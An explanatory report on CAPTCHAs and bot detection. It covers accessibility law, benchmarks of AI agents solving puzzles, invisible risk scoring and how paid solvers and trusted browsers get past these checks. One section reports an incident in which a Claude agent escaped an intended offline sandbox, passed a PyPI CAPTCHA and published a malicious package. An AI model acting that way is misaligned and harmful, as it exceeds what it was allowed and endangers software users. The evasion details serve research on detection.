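The newer rule arrived with version 2.2 in 2023 and concerns logging in. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* defines a cognitive function test as a task that requires the user to remember, manipulate or transcribe information. That covers solving puzzles, doing sums and copying out characters, and also remembering a password. No step of a login may require such a test unless one of four exceptions applies:

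- there is another way to log in that involves no such test;
- the user can get help with it, for example from a password manager or by pasting;
- the test is to recognize objects;
- the test is to recognize a picture or other non-text content that the user gave the site earlier.

This rule belongs to Level AA, the middle of WCAG's three levels. The strictest level, AAA, has its own version, which W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.9 Accessible Authentication (Enhanced) (Level AAA)* describes as the same rule without the last two exceptions. The table shows how both versions apply to some common login steps, assuming the site offers no other way to log in.

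| What the user must do | Level AA | Level AAA |
|---|---|---|
| Type distorted letters, or digits from a recording | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Rotate a model animal to face a given way | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Pick the pictures that contain a car | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Pick out a photograph they uploaded earlier | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Enter a password, with pasting and password managers enabled | Allowed | Allowed |
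| Press a button on a security key | Allowed | Allowed |

The familiar grid of pictures is therefore still allowed at the middle level, but only if it tests recognition alone. A test that asked people to multiply the number of cats by the number of dogs would fail. Adding an audio version doesn't make a text CAPTCHA pass if the user has to type out what they hear. The rule also applies when the test appears only occasionally, such as after several wrong passwords. W3C advises sites to avoid the two recognition exceptions if possible, because these exceptions don't fully serve people with cognitive disabilities.

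The larger gap is that the newer rule covers only people who already have an account. When the shopper from the T-shirt example first signs up, the shop can give her any puzzle that the older rule permits. Sites most want a CAPTCHA at sign-up, because that is where spammers create accounts in bulk.

### Where the rules are law

WCAG is binding only where a law adopts it, and several of the main laws use editions older than the login rule. In the United States, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to follow WCAG 2.0, and the Justice Department's 2024 rule for state and local governments uses 2.1. The 2021 edition of EN 301 549, the European standard for public-sector websites, also follows 2.1. Britain's accessibility regulations cover public-sector websites too, but since October 2024 the government has checked those sites against WCAG 2.2 at level AA, which includes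 the login rule.

In the European Union, private shops fall under a different law, the European Accessibility Act, which has applied to online shops and consumer banking since June 2025. It exempts the smallest service companies. The act requires the identification, security and payment functions of an online shop to be "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust." A CAPTCHA that a blind customer can't make out by ear appears to fail this requirement, but the act doesn't mention CAPTCHAs or set a limit on how many people may fail one.

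The older WCAG rule is in every edition these laws use, so it has the widest legal force. A shop can meet it with a grid of pictures and an audio button, even though a deaf-blind customer can use neither.

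## Can AI agents pass CAPTCHAs?

In 2025, AI agents mostly could not pass CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 20 types of puzzle, with tasks such as clicking icons in a given order, sliding a piece into a gap, or counting. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, running on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%, and agents running on eight other models solved between 5% and 25%.

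The collection holds 225 puzzles, but each agent tried only one of each type. Nearly all the agents' scores are multiples of 5%, so a score of 40% seems to mean that an agent solved eight of twenty puzzles. The researchers made the puzzles themselves because the companies that sell CAPTCHAs don't publish theirs. They left out warped letters and simple picture tests, reasoning that ordinary software could already solve them.

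The agents often understood a puzzle but failed to carry out the solution. MBZUAI, the researchers' university, reports in *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents* (2025) that o3 correctly described where a dot should go but kept clicking somewhere else. On a slider puzzle, it moved the handle back and forth without stopping at the right spot.

Newer models have surpassed these results. In February 2026, much of the same team reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 passed every time on one of the older types, which asks for a particular animal. Leading models also passed 80% to 90% of the time on a bingo puzzle that requires swapping two squares to complete a row. The 2025 agents could sometimes solve bingo puzzles too, so these two types may overstate the newer models' progress. Progress on sliders would be more convincing, and a later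 benchmark covers those.

### Eight models, ten kinds of puzzle

Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as agents on ten families of puzzle in *HLL* (Humanity's Last Line of Verification). The agents had to type distorted text, align a slider, place a jigsaw piece, pick the patch missing from a picture, choose pictures by category, click icons in order, click objects in a photograph in order, put swapped tiles back, complete a row of five on a board, and solve small logic or arithmetic problems.

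Every family appeared on both a plain page and a page cluttered with other content, including decoy buttons. Five families also had harder variants, with narrower tolerances, more options or less distinctive pictures. For eight families, a further condition required the agent's actions to fit its answer. The table gives the average pass rates. Its last two columns cover these eight families, without and with the check on actions.

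| Model | Plain pages | Cluttered pages | Hard variants | Answer only | Answer and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |
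| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.5% |

On plain pages, Claude Opus 4.6 passed at least 96% of the time on eight of the ten CAPTCHA families, including slider alignment at 98%. It did worse at clicking icons in order (56%) and at the board puzzle (63%). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the board puzzle 88% of the time. Four of the eight models transcribed distorted text without any mistakes.

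The averages understate the drop on the hard variants, because the five families that have them were ones Claude Opus 4.6 already scored well on. On those five, its score fell from 98% to 62%, GPT-5.4's from 79% to 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 74% to 24%. Harder puzzles do still lower agents' scores, but they help a website only if they hinder agents more than people, and no people took any of the HLL tests. A slider with a smaller handle and a tighter tolerance, for example, is also harder for anyone with a tremor.

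A 90% pass rate is also hard to interpret without human results for the same puzzles. The best agent's rate is higher than the roughly 81% that people achieved on reCAPTCHA's picture tests in the 2023 study of Mechanical Turk workers, but the puzzles and conditions were different. The agents had up to 20 minutes for each HLL puzzle. The benchmark also runs in a simulator that doesn't reproduce the hidden scoring a commercial product would add, so an agent could answer correctly there and still fail on a real site.

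### When the actions had to fit the answer

In the last condition, the page records the agent's actions, and an attempt counts only if the answer is right and the record supports it. For example, an agent that puts a jumbled picture back together must have made real swaps, each a legal move.

The check changed the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 45.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 88.0% to 23.8%. If Opus got as many answers right as before, the check rejected nearly three quarters of them. Its losses varied widely by puzzle, from almost none on the board puzzle (63% to 60%) to a fall from 97% to zero on the swapped tiles.

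Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at finding missing patches when its actions were checked (40%) than when they weren't (15%), even though the check can only turn passes into failures. Song and colleagues ran the conditions in separate batches, so the two figures come from different attempts, and differences of ten or twenty points on a single family may mean little. The fall in Opus's average is probably too large to explain that way.

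Without human results, HLL can't show how many people a website would turn away by checking actions as well as answers. Someone who moves a slider with the keyboard, for example, may not produce the drag that a rule expects. The missing results matter even more here than on the hard variants, because a rule that rejected everybody would reduce every agent's pass rate to zero and look like the best rule. A pass rate of 45.0% is also a concern for a site that allows retries, since an agent that fails can try again.

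The benchmark also doesn't cover Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which are newer than all eight models in the table.

### Puzzles built around what agents do badly

After models caught up on older puzzles, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* introduced 27 new puzzle families based on tasks on which agents were still much worse than people. In several, a shape or word is visible only while the dots that form it are moving, so a single screenshot shows just noise. In others, visitors must count the holes in a shape, work out which cube a flat pattern folds into, follow an object as it passes behind another, or drag jigsaw pieces into place. A program can generate puzzles in 25 of the families, along with the correct answers.

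People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, while the agents did very badly:

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.9% |

No agent solved any puzzles in 11 of the 27 families. Letting Gemini 3 Flash reason for longer raised its pass rate only from 0.6% to 3.2%. On a smaller set of puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate ranged from zero to 4.4% depending on the software that connected it to the browser, so a pass rate measures the whole agent and not just the model.

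The selection process explains part of the gap between models and people. The researchers kept a puzzle family only if Gemini 3 Flash passed fewer than 30% of the trial puzzles and people passed more than 90%, which almost guarantees a large gap for that model. But the selection doesn't explain why five other models also failed, one from the same product line and one from each of four others. The weaknesses seem to have been common to the models of early 2026.

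GPT-5.2 was so slow and expensive that it attempted only 135 puzzles, five from each family, so its 5.9% pass rate represents just eight passes. The run cost $3,122, or about $390 per pass, and the researchers argue that costs like this would ruin an attacker. In their own results, though, Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles for $6.50 and passed about 14, at less than 50 cents per pass. Whether that is too expensive for an attacker depends on what a fake account is worth and how many failures the site tolerates before it blocks the visitor.

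The eight participants without a computer science background found the puzzles harder than the others did, but still did far better than any agent. The results are not broken down by age or disability. All 27 puzzle families are visual, so a blind visitor would need some other test. The researchers acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can burden disabled people more than others and leave alternative versions to future work. Most of the puzzles would also fail the newer accessibility rule if a site used them at login.

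### Two reports from September 2026

Two stories about stronger models circulated in the same month and seemed to contradict each other.

The first came from Anthropic, which published an assessment of several incidents involving its Claude models. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was doing a cybersecurity exercise that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The agent set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an account, and the sign-up page had a CAPTCHA.

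The transcript shows the agent struggling with CAPTCHAs. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's finding that the first CAPTCHA takes up pages 45 to 140, and that the agent was stuck again from page 480 to 505. The whole transcript is 1,022 pages long (Capelouto, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, 2026). In one test, the agent had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same pictures so many times that the challenge expired and it had to start again.

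In the second story, Financial News' *'I'm Not a Robot' (OpenAI Astra)* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 stages of "I'm Not a Robot," Neal Agarwal's browser game of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. Its source was an X post by Sharif Shamim, whom the newspaper describes as an OpenAI developer. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) compared the two stories, noted that none of the reports about Astra were official, and wrote, "It’s hard to know what to believe right now."

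The CAPTCHA took the Claude agent a great deal of time but didn't stop it. According to Anthropic, the agent registered an account and published three versions of its package, and 15 outside systems installed it. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The agent had more trouble getting a phone number, which it wanted in order to register an email address. It spent a long stretch of the session looking for one, never got it, and had to find a different route to an account.

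That session involved one model and a couple of websites, and nobody designed it to test CAPTCHAs. It happened before the end of July, when Anthropic first disclosed the incident. The Astra run involved a newer model, but a game is a poor substitute for a controlled test. One completed game doesn't give a pass rate, and the game isn't designed to be easy for people. One of Schneier's readers couldn't get past level 4, where the player has to pick out the vegetables, and another had reached level 21 after looking up help with tic-tac-toe.

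The best agents of September 2026 could probably pass many CAPTCHAs, some of them slowly. The two stories don't show how often they pass, and neither HLL nor *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* includes Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The closest later evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* had relied partly on the idea that people grasp an interactive task quickly while agents plan too much. Luo and colleagues had seen an example in 2025, when a person counted three steps in a puzzle that meant clicking icons in order and o3 counted five. Judging by the ARC results, this difference is disappearing. However, ARC-AGI-3 is not a CAPTCHA benchmark, and an agent that is good at it might still be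 unable to see a shape in moving dots.

### The seller's view

The companies that run CAPTCHAs have much better data than any of these researchers, but they also have something to sell. In a post on its own website, *hCaptcha CAPTCHAs: Highly Effective Against Bots and Agents in 2026*, hCaptcha (2026) claims that sites regularly see 70% to 90% less attack traffic after they install its paid product, even where they already had other defenses.

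The claim may well be true, but it doesn't show whether agents can solve the puzzles. Attack traffic can fall because attackers fail the puzzles, because solving them takes too long, or because attackers move on to another site. The paid product also includes hidden checks, and the figure doesn't separate their effect from that of the puzzles. If companies tend to buy protection when an attack is at its worst, traffic would often fall afterwards anyway. The post also gives no false rejection rate, so readers can't tell how many customers the product kept out along with the attackers.

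Its more persuasive argument is that a CAPTCHA still slows down agents that can solve it. The added time and expense matter much more to an attacker who needs a hundred thousand accounts than to a shopper who needs one. The Claude incident fits this argument fairly well. PyPI's CAPTCHA delayed the agent, which complained about time lost on "hCaptcha round-trips". That complaint suggests the CAPTCHA was hCaptcha's, though PyPI may not use the paid version. But an attacker with one valuable target can simply wait out the delay.

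The post also says that hCaptcha quickly discards or changes any puzzle that automated programs begin to solve more often. This is sensible, and it implies that no single puzzle will last. It also requires hCaptcha to know which successful visitors were programs. A puzzle can't show that once agents pass it, so the company must get the information elsewhere, presumably from the hidden checks.

### Attention checks in online surveys

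Online surveys have their own control, the attention check. This is a question with an obvious right answer, such as an instruction to tick "strongly disagree" on this line. It is meant to catch people who click through for the payment without reading the questions.

The survey-taking agent that Westwood built in 2025 passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. These checks test whether a respondent reads and follows a written instruction, which is easy for an AI agent because it reads every line. They don't involve interpreting images or dragging objects, so the result is little evidence of how well the agent can perceive.

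Attention checks therefore wrongly rank agents above people, because a tired or bored person misses an instruction that an agent follows. If a researcher drops everyone who fails, agents make up a larger share of the remaining sample than before. The checks can still serve their original purpose of finding careless people if the researcher has some other reason to think that the respondents are people.

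### Why a perceptual weakness doesn't last

An agent's vision and its precision with a mouse may change with every new model, whereas bears' paws don't get any better at gripping Yosemite's bear canister.

A weakness of this kind is still useful while it lasts. The worst model in HLL passed 9% of the plain puzzles and the best passed 90%, so a puzzle that no longer stops the best agents may still stop many of the cheap ones, which spammers presumably prefer. Nearly all agents can also fail a new type of puzzle for a while, as *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* showed. That may be enough to protect a concert ticket sale that lasts one afternoon.

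But most of the people working to remove these weaknesses aren't spammers. Luo and colleagues started working on CAPTCHAs because the shopping agent they were building kept getting stuck on them at login and checkout. A shopping agent needs to hit small buttons, drag sliders and remember what it has already selected, so developers would fix these faults even if CAPTCHAs didn't exist. Fixing them helps people like Léonie Watson buy clothes, but it also makes CAPTCHAs that rely on those faults less secure.

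Publishing a puzzle speeds this up. Luo told MBZUAI that he wanted his team's benchmark to push the development of future models, and said in the same interview that static benchmarks "become obsolete very quickly." Automatically generating new puzzles prevents anyone from memorizing the answers, but models can still get better at the underlying skill. Developers could even use the same generator to produce an endless supply of training puzzles with known answers.

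hCaptcha expects the differences between human and machine perception to be "very difficult to eradicate" and to stay useful for years. It could be right that some difference will always exist. Human vision has peculiarities that nobody has a commercial reason to copy exactly. For a CAPTCHA, though, a difference has to meet several conditions at once: nearly everyone must find the task easy, agents must find it hard, and it has to work on a cheap phone in a few seconds. The set of tasks that meet all of them gets smaller as models improve, and people's abilities don't move to compensate. Designers who run out of easy tasks will be tempted to use ones that are merely easy for most people.

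A site may not notice when agents become able to solve its CAPTCHA. An agent's correct answer looks the same as a person's, so the pass rate can rise or stay level while the protection disappears. To keep the CAPTCHA working, the site would have to test new models against it constantly and have a replacement ready. Each replacement would need a trial with people, including older and disabled people.

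## What do invisible bot checks measure?

Once agents can solve a puzzle, a correct answer is no longer evidence of a person, so sites look for other evidence. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) searched the front pages of 350,174 popular websites for four leading bot checks. They found at least one on 35,786 pages. About two thirds of these pages used reCAPTCHA v3, which sets no puzzle and only returns a risk score, and another 5% used Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to a CAPTCHA. The true number of sites using these checks must be higher, because sites usually put them on sign-up and login pages rather than the front page.

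### How the evidence becomes a verdict

In the T-shirt errand, the shop's page starts collecting evidence for Google as soon as it loads. According to *How Google Cloud Fraud Defense Leverages AI/ML to Protect The Internet* (Roy, 2026), Google uses different machine-learning models to assess the reputation of any identifiers it can see, how the visitor uses the page, and the device. The last models in the chain are simple ones that add up weighted evidence, so Google can trace a low score to a reason such as "Low reputation client" or "Suspicious browsing behavior."

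Invisible bot checks have to score visitors while they wait. Fast models use data from the current visit and the visitor's existing reputation. Slower models use behavior over several visits, and Google trains less compute-intensive models to reproduce their results quickly enough to use during the visit. A visitor's score therefore depends partly on what they did on earlier days.

Turnstile works more like a browser inspection. According to Cloudflare, it runs small tests in the background. Some look for browser quirks and signs of human behavior, and others make the device do a little computation. The computation makes each visit slightly more expensive for somebody who sends millions, but it can't separate people from agents, since the device does the work either way. In the mode Cloudflare recommends, Turnstile decides whether to show a checkbox based on the visitor's apparent risk. The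 site then gets a pass or a fail rather than a score.

Cloudflare has since extended this kind of inspection from single moments to whole visits. In *Introducing Precursor*, Elmore and Wolters present a tool that tracks mouse movement, typing rhythm and similar process signals throughout a visit. They reason that automation can now look human for a few seconds at login but rarely for a whole session.

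### From a score to a decision

reCAPTCHA's scale has 11 levels, but a site sees only four of them (0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9) until it adds a billing account, according to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*. On such a site, every threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 has the same effect, so a shop that finds 0.5 too strict has to drop all the way to 0.3 before anything changes.

Google advises sites to run the check for a while without acting on it, look at their own traffic, and then choose a threshold. Scores from the first week may differ from later ones because the system is still learning what is normal for the site. A site needs to know how many people each threshold would reject, but the trial only shows the total number of visitors it would reject, including bots.

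The harm a bot check does depends as much on how a site treats visitors who score below the threshold as on where the threshold is. Google Cloud recommends acting in the background instead of blocking them. A shop can ask for an email code or a second login factor, and a social network can send a doubtful comment to a moderator. Someone wrongly flagged then loses a minute instead of their account.

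Sites can also report mistakes to Google. Google Cloud's *Best practices for protection from automated threats* tells shops to label any visit that later leads to a fraudulent purchase or a chargeback. But a customer who gives up at the check produces no chargeback, and the shop has no particular reason to review her visit. The feedback is therefore probably better at identifying agents that got in than people who didn't. Roy does mention one kind of evidence that a visitor is legitimate, which is passing a second login factor, and says the models allow for errors in the labels.

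Google replaces its models often, sometimes within weeks, while sites don't change their thresholds. Roy says a final calibration step keeps the scores stable, so that a site with a threshold of 0.3 has about the same false positive rate (called the false rejection rate in this report) after each replacement. About 30% of visits with a calibrated score of 0.3 should also be legitimate.

I don't think a score can always do both, as some invented numbers show.

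Suppose a pattern of evidence appears in 10% of people and 30% of bots. On a normal day with 900 people and 100 bots, 90 people and 30 bots fit the pattern, so 75% of those visits are legitimate and the calibrated score is 0.75. Then an attack raises the number of bots to 2,700. Now 810 bots fit the pattern along with the same 90 people, and the calibrated score drops to 0.1. If Google recalibrates to the new traffic, those 90 people fall below the threshold even though their behavior hasn't changed. If it doesn't, they still get in, but a score of 0.75 no longer means that 75% of such visits are legitimate. Roy doesn't discuss this conflict. The post mentions that Google continuously tracks AUC, but gives no value for it and no false rejection rate.

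### What Fraud Defense changed

Google's move to Fraud Defense in April 2026 did not change the scoring path. Existing customers kept their settings and prices. Ousat and colleagues ran their experiments before the change and later found the same verification steps under the new name.

The additions Zhen describes are a dashboard that identifies and classifies agent traffic, and a policy engine that lets a site set rules by risk score, type of automation and agent identity. The old product gave sites only the score. Now a shop could, for instance, admit an identified shopping agent and challenge an unidentified one that behaves the same way.

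The new challenge is a QR code, meant to involve a person in the process. Google is also testing a challenge in which visitors wave or make other gestures at a webcam. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* that people who can't make the gestures get the visual and audio tests instead. This alternative is fairer to people who can't use their hands, but an agent that can solve those older tests can use it too.

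### Paid solvers and trusted browsers

The best independent evidence on what these checks respond to comes from *Broken Gates*. Ousat's team at Florida International University set up seven login pages protected by commercial products and kept them online for more than eight months before the final tests. They first tested the pages with seven paid solving services, which return answers to other companies' CAPTCHAs for half a cent or less per answer. Each service made 100 attempts at every check it supported.

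| Check | Services that offered to solve it | Attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha, easy setting | 2 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard setting | 2 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v2 (tick box or invisible, with pictures if in doubt) | 7 | 100% |
| Turnstile | 6 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3, threshold 0.5 | 7 | 0% to 63%, average 23% |

Puzzles gave almost no protection against anyone willing to pay a solving service. reCAPTCHA v3 did much better. Services got past it 23% of the time on average, but three never succeeded and one succeeded 63% of the time. The average slightly overstates the protection, because a sensible attacker would hire the service with the 63% success rate.

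Some solving services employ people. The slower response times in the study are consistent with human workers, but also with a real browser running behind the service. reCAPTCHA v3 may therefore have rejected some attempts that a person had worked on, which is what a site would want. Ousat and colleagues think the score stayed low because it reflects the whole visit, and an answer produced elsewhere includes little of a visitor's history.

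They then tested what the checks were reacting to by keeping each AI agent the same and changing the browser and account it used. With reCAPTCHA v3, four agents that differed in how human their typing and clicking looked all scored 0.1 when the browser and account had not earned trust. With a trusted browser and account, the same agents got in on 18 to 20 of 20 attempts, and the few failures came from agents that didn't finish the login.

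The choice of AI model did not change the verdict either. Across four models, with 100 attempts each per agent, more capable models completed more logins. Completion rates ranged from 55% to 99%, but every completed login scored at least 0.9.

Turnstile's result depended on the browser software and the technical method the agent used to control it. A trusted account didn't change the result for any of the four agents. A trusted account mattered most for Google's checks, but even with one, the invisible version of reCAPTCHA v2 admitted only two of the four agents.

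These results come from one set of test pages and only from desktop Chrome, and Google's scoring can change over time. Ousat and colleagues argue that a site can't fix the problem by raising its threshold, because trusted agents already score as high as genuine users. That is plausible, but they report no scores from genuine users.

The T-shirt shopper's agent works in her own browser, so it would probably share the trust she has built up there, and the shop would let it in. That is convenient for her, but the check would have recognized her browser without establishing whether she was at the keyboard. The shop would also let in a spammer's agent with a trusted account, and the spammer can use that account again.

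### Tests by companies that sell detectors

Two companies have compared their own detectors with competitors' products, and each company's own product did best. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five hidden checks, including Roundtable's own product, Proof of Human. Automated visitors filled in a sign-up form, a survey and a product review, unlocked an article and took part in a psychology experiment. There were 150 sessions per check. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Proof of Human had the highest rate, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, and Turnstile was among the lowest two.

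Despite the title, only a third of the sessions came from AI agents. Another third came from simple scripts, and the rest from tools that take over a person's real browser. Roundtable also counted hCaptcha as successful whenever it showed a challenge that the agent didn't complete. Many agents refuse to attempt CAPTCHAs, and most that tried could solve them easily, so Roundtable calls the hCaptcha figure an upper bound.

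Resemble AI ran the other test. Rijo (2026) reports in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that six existing tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised AI agents, while the company's own product caught at least 98.8%. Rijo notes that neither figure comes with a sample size or a human error rate. Roundtable didn't measure false rejections of people either, and lists this as a limitation of its test.

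Roundtable's ranking agrees with *Broken Gates* in one respect: both found Turnstile easier for automation to pass than reCAPTCHA v3. Roundtable attributes reCAPTCHA v3's stronger result to its analysis of behavior, and describes Turnstile as relying mainly on the device and network. But *Broken Gates* found that Turnstile responded to how an agent produced its clicks and typing, while reCAPTCHA v3 responded mostly to trust.

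*Broken Gates* is more convincing on this question because it varied the browser and account but kept the agent the same. Roundtable compared whole products that differ in many ways and gave only overall results, so readers can't tell whether tools working in a real person's browser were harder to detect. Their results also differ for agents on remote computers. Roundtable shows ChatGPT agent getting past reCAPTCHA v3 on the sign-up form, whereas no remotely hosted agent in *Broken Gates* did so consistently. Differences in the agents and sites tested may be enough to explain this.

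### People who look like bots

With no false rejection rate from any of these tests, the evidence on wrongly flagged people is indirect. Google's own reason codes are a good place to start. One of the five means that the visit matches the behavior of an automated agent. The other four describe circumstances that a person could easily be in (the examples are illustrations, not measured cases):

| Reason for the score | Someone it might describe |
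|---|---|
| The visit comes from an illegitimate environment | A person with a modified phone |
| The source sends more traffic than normal | A student on a university network |
| The visit differs a lot from the site's usual pattern | A person who navigates by keyboard |
| The site has too little traffic for a good analysis | Any customer of a small shop |

Shared networks are the best-documented problem. Cloudflare gives the example of an apartment building whose internet provider routes everyone through one address. When several residents open the same site, the burst of requests looks like a bot, and the site blocks them. A single address can serve hundreds or thousands of users, and Cloudflare warns in *One IP address, many users* of "significant collateral damage," especially in developing regions. Addresses shared in this way send about 16 times as many requests as unshared ones and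 are three times as likely to run into a limit on traffic. Their bot scores are similar, so the harm comes mainly from a cruder rule that counts requests per address.

Unusual software can also raise a visitor's chance of being blocked. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) sent automated browsers to the home pages of 10,000 popular sites. Chromium, the software on which Chrome is based, was blocked on 15.2% of sites when it ran without a visible window and on 7.2% when it ran with one. This suggests that a single software detail can double a visitor's chance of being blocked, even when it visits the same pages and behaves the same way. Blocking also varied with the company that carried the site's traffic. Among sites behind Cloudflare, 37.0% blocked at least one of the four browser set-ups, compared with 5.1% of sites behind Google. Every visitor was a program, so none of these blocks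 turned away a person by mistake.

People who avoid Google's software face a more direct obstacle. According to a Google support page cited in Holwerda (2026), *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services*, an Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services to complete reCAPTCHA's mobile verification. Most Android phones have it, but phones running independent versions of Android, which some people use to block trackers and ads, may not. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, objects that the scheme will let companies block these users.

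In *Broken Gates*, Ousat and colleagues recommend attestation, in which a device supplies evidence of what software it is running, because it ties trust to a device and makes it harder for an attacker to move elsewhere. But attestation also excludes people whose devices Google or Apple won't vouch for.

If reCAPTCHA v3 gives an agent a score of 0.1 because its browser and account have not built up trust, a person with a new computer and a new account might also score badly. This is only an inference, because the study didn't test it, and the person's behavior might make up for some of the missing history.

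There is even less evidence about people who use assistive technology, apart from W3C's report that some keyboard users who ticked the reCAPTCHA box still had to solve a picture test. Cloudflare states that Turnstile meets WCAG 2.2 at level AA, but that standard covers whether people can perceive and operate what is on the page. A hidden check could meet it and still mistake a screen-reader user for a program.

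Data from browser makers could help show whether privacy settings lead to more challenges, without relying on the companies that sell the checks. According to Mozilla's *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection*, Firefox counts encounters with five CAPTCHA providers, including Turnstile, and records them separately for normal and private browsing and for different levels of tracking protection.

### What people give up to skip the puzzle

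Hidden checks do save time. Elmore and Wolters report that Turnstile runs nearly 3 billion times a day. If every run spared someone a ten-second picture test, about the time the students at Irvine needed, it would save about 950 years of human time a day. The true figure is far lower, because many visitors are programs and most people would never have been shown a picture test, but even a hundredth of it would be more than nine years a day.

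In return, a company observes visitors, who may not know they are dealing with it. How much data it keeps depends on the design. Cloudflare says Turnstile doesn't read what people type into forms. Precursor records the rhythm of typing but not the keys, and doesn't tie what it collects to accounts or lasting profiles. Google's slower models, by contrast, need data kept across several visits. Zhen describes a pool of fraud data that protects more than 14 million domains.

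That longer record may be why reCAPTCHA v3 resisted the paid services when Turnstile did not. If so, the added security comes at the expense of visitors' privacy, which they lose even when an agent with a trusted account passes the check. Some visitors also save less time than others. Someone who blocks trackers gives the check less data and may still get the puzzle, which is hardest for people who can't see it.

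A visitor turned away because of her score never sees it. Google gives its reasons only to the site, and only if the site has added a billing account, so a small shop without one may be unable to tell a customer why it keeps blocking her.

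## Do agents that pass still behave differently from people?

Commercial risk scores combine a visitor's behavior with evidence about the browser, network and account, so they don't measure how well behavior alone distinguishes agents from people. Researchers have begun to test behavior separately using process signals, which are evidence from how a visitor did a task rather than from whether the answer was right.

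For example, suppose an image grid has nine pictures, numbered in reading order, with cars in 1, 3, 4 and 8. One visitor clicks 1, 3, 4 and 8. Another clicks 4, 1, 8 and 9, unselects 9, then clicks 3.

| | First visitor | Second visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures submitted | 1, 3, 4, 8 | 1, 3, 4, 8 |
| Clicks in reading order | Yes | No |
| Switches between moving up and moving down the grid | 0 | 2 |
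| Extra pictures selected along the way | 0 | 1 |

If two visitors give the correct answer but behave differently, a CAPTCHA that checks only the answer passes both. Neither pattern of behavior is obviously the human one, since a tidy person could produce the neater pattern as easily as an agent could. A detector has to learn from past visits how often people and agents produce each pattern.

Real agents do have odd habits. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, GPT-5 kept selecting and unselecting the same square. When one object stretched over several squares, all three agents in the test nearly always picked a perfect rectangle. (The rectangles are a difference in the answer rather than the process.)

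### Thirty short tasks

*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of process signals so far. To pass its "Process Turing Test", a machine must reach its answers the way people do, however good the answers are.

The study gave 30 tasks, each lasting under a minute, to 97 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through the same web pages, 50 times each. Two of the tasks were image grids. Most of the others came from cognitive psychology, such as recalling a string of digits or choosing repeatedly among decks of cards that carry different risks. The process signals included whether mistakes in recalling digits fell at the beginning, middle or end of the string, and how often a player stayed with a deck after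 a win and left it after a loss.

On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's. For these tasks, the researchers trained programs called classifiers to tell people from agents. Classifiers given only the result had a mean AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.88 for classifiers given the process signals.

The 0.55 is partly due to selection, because these are the tasks on which the scores matched. On the other 17 tasks, results alone gave 0.80 and process signals gave 0.87, a much smaller gain. The comparison is also between a single total and several signals, some of which are scores, such as accuracy on the hardest sequences. The study is therefore convincing evidence that a detailed record of a session separates people from these agents better than one total does, but weaker evidence that the two groups think differently.

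The samples are also narrow. The 150 agent runs come from three models, so they are closer to three individuals tested 50 times each than to 150 different agents. The classifiers were trained on the same three models they had to recognize, and newer models have since replaced all three. The people all came from one online pool. Three of the four authors work for Roundtable, whose detector, Proof of Human, did best in the company's own comparison of products.

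Some of the 97 participants counted as people may have been agents. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, examined the reaction times of 39 Prolific participants and found that several looked more like simulated data than like a person's. If the human group did include a few agents, they would have made the two groups look more alike, and the true AUC would probably be higher than 0.88.

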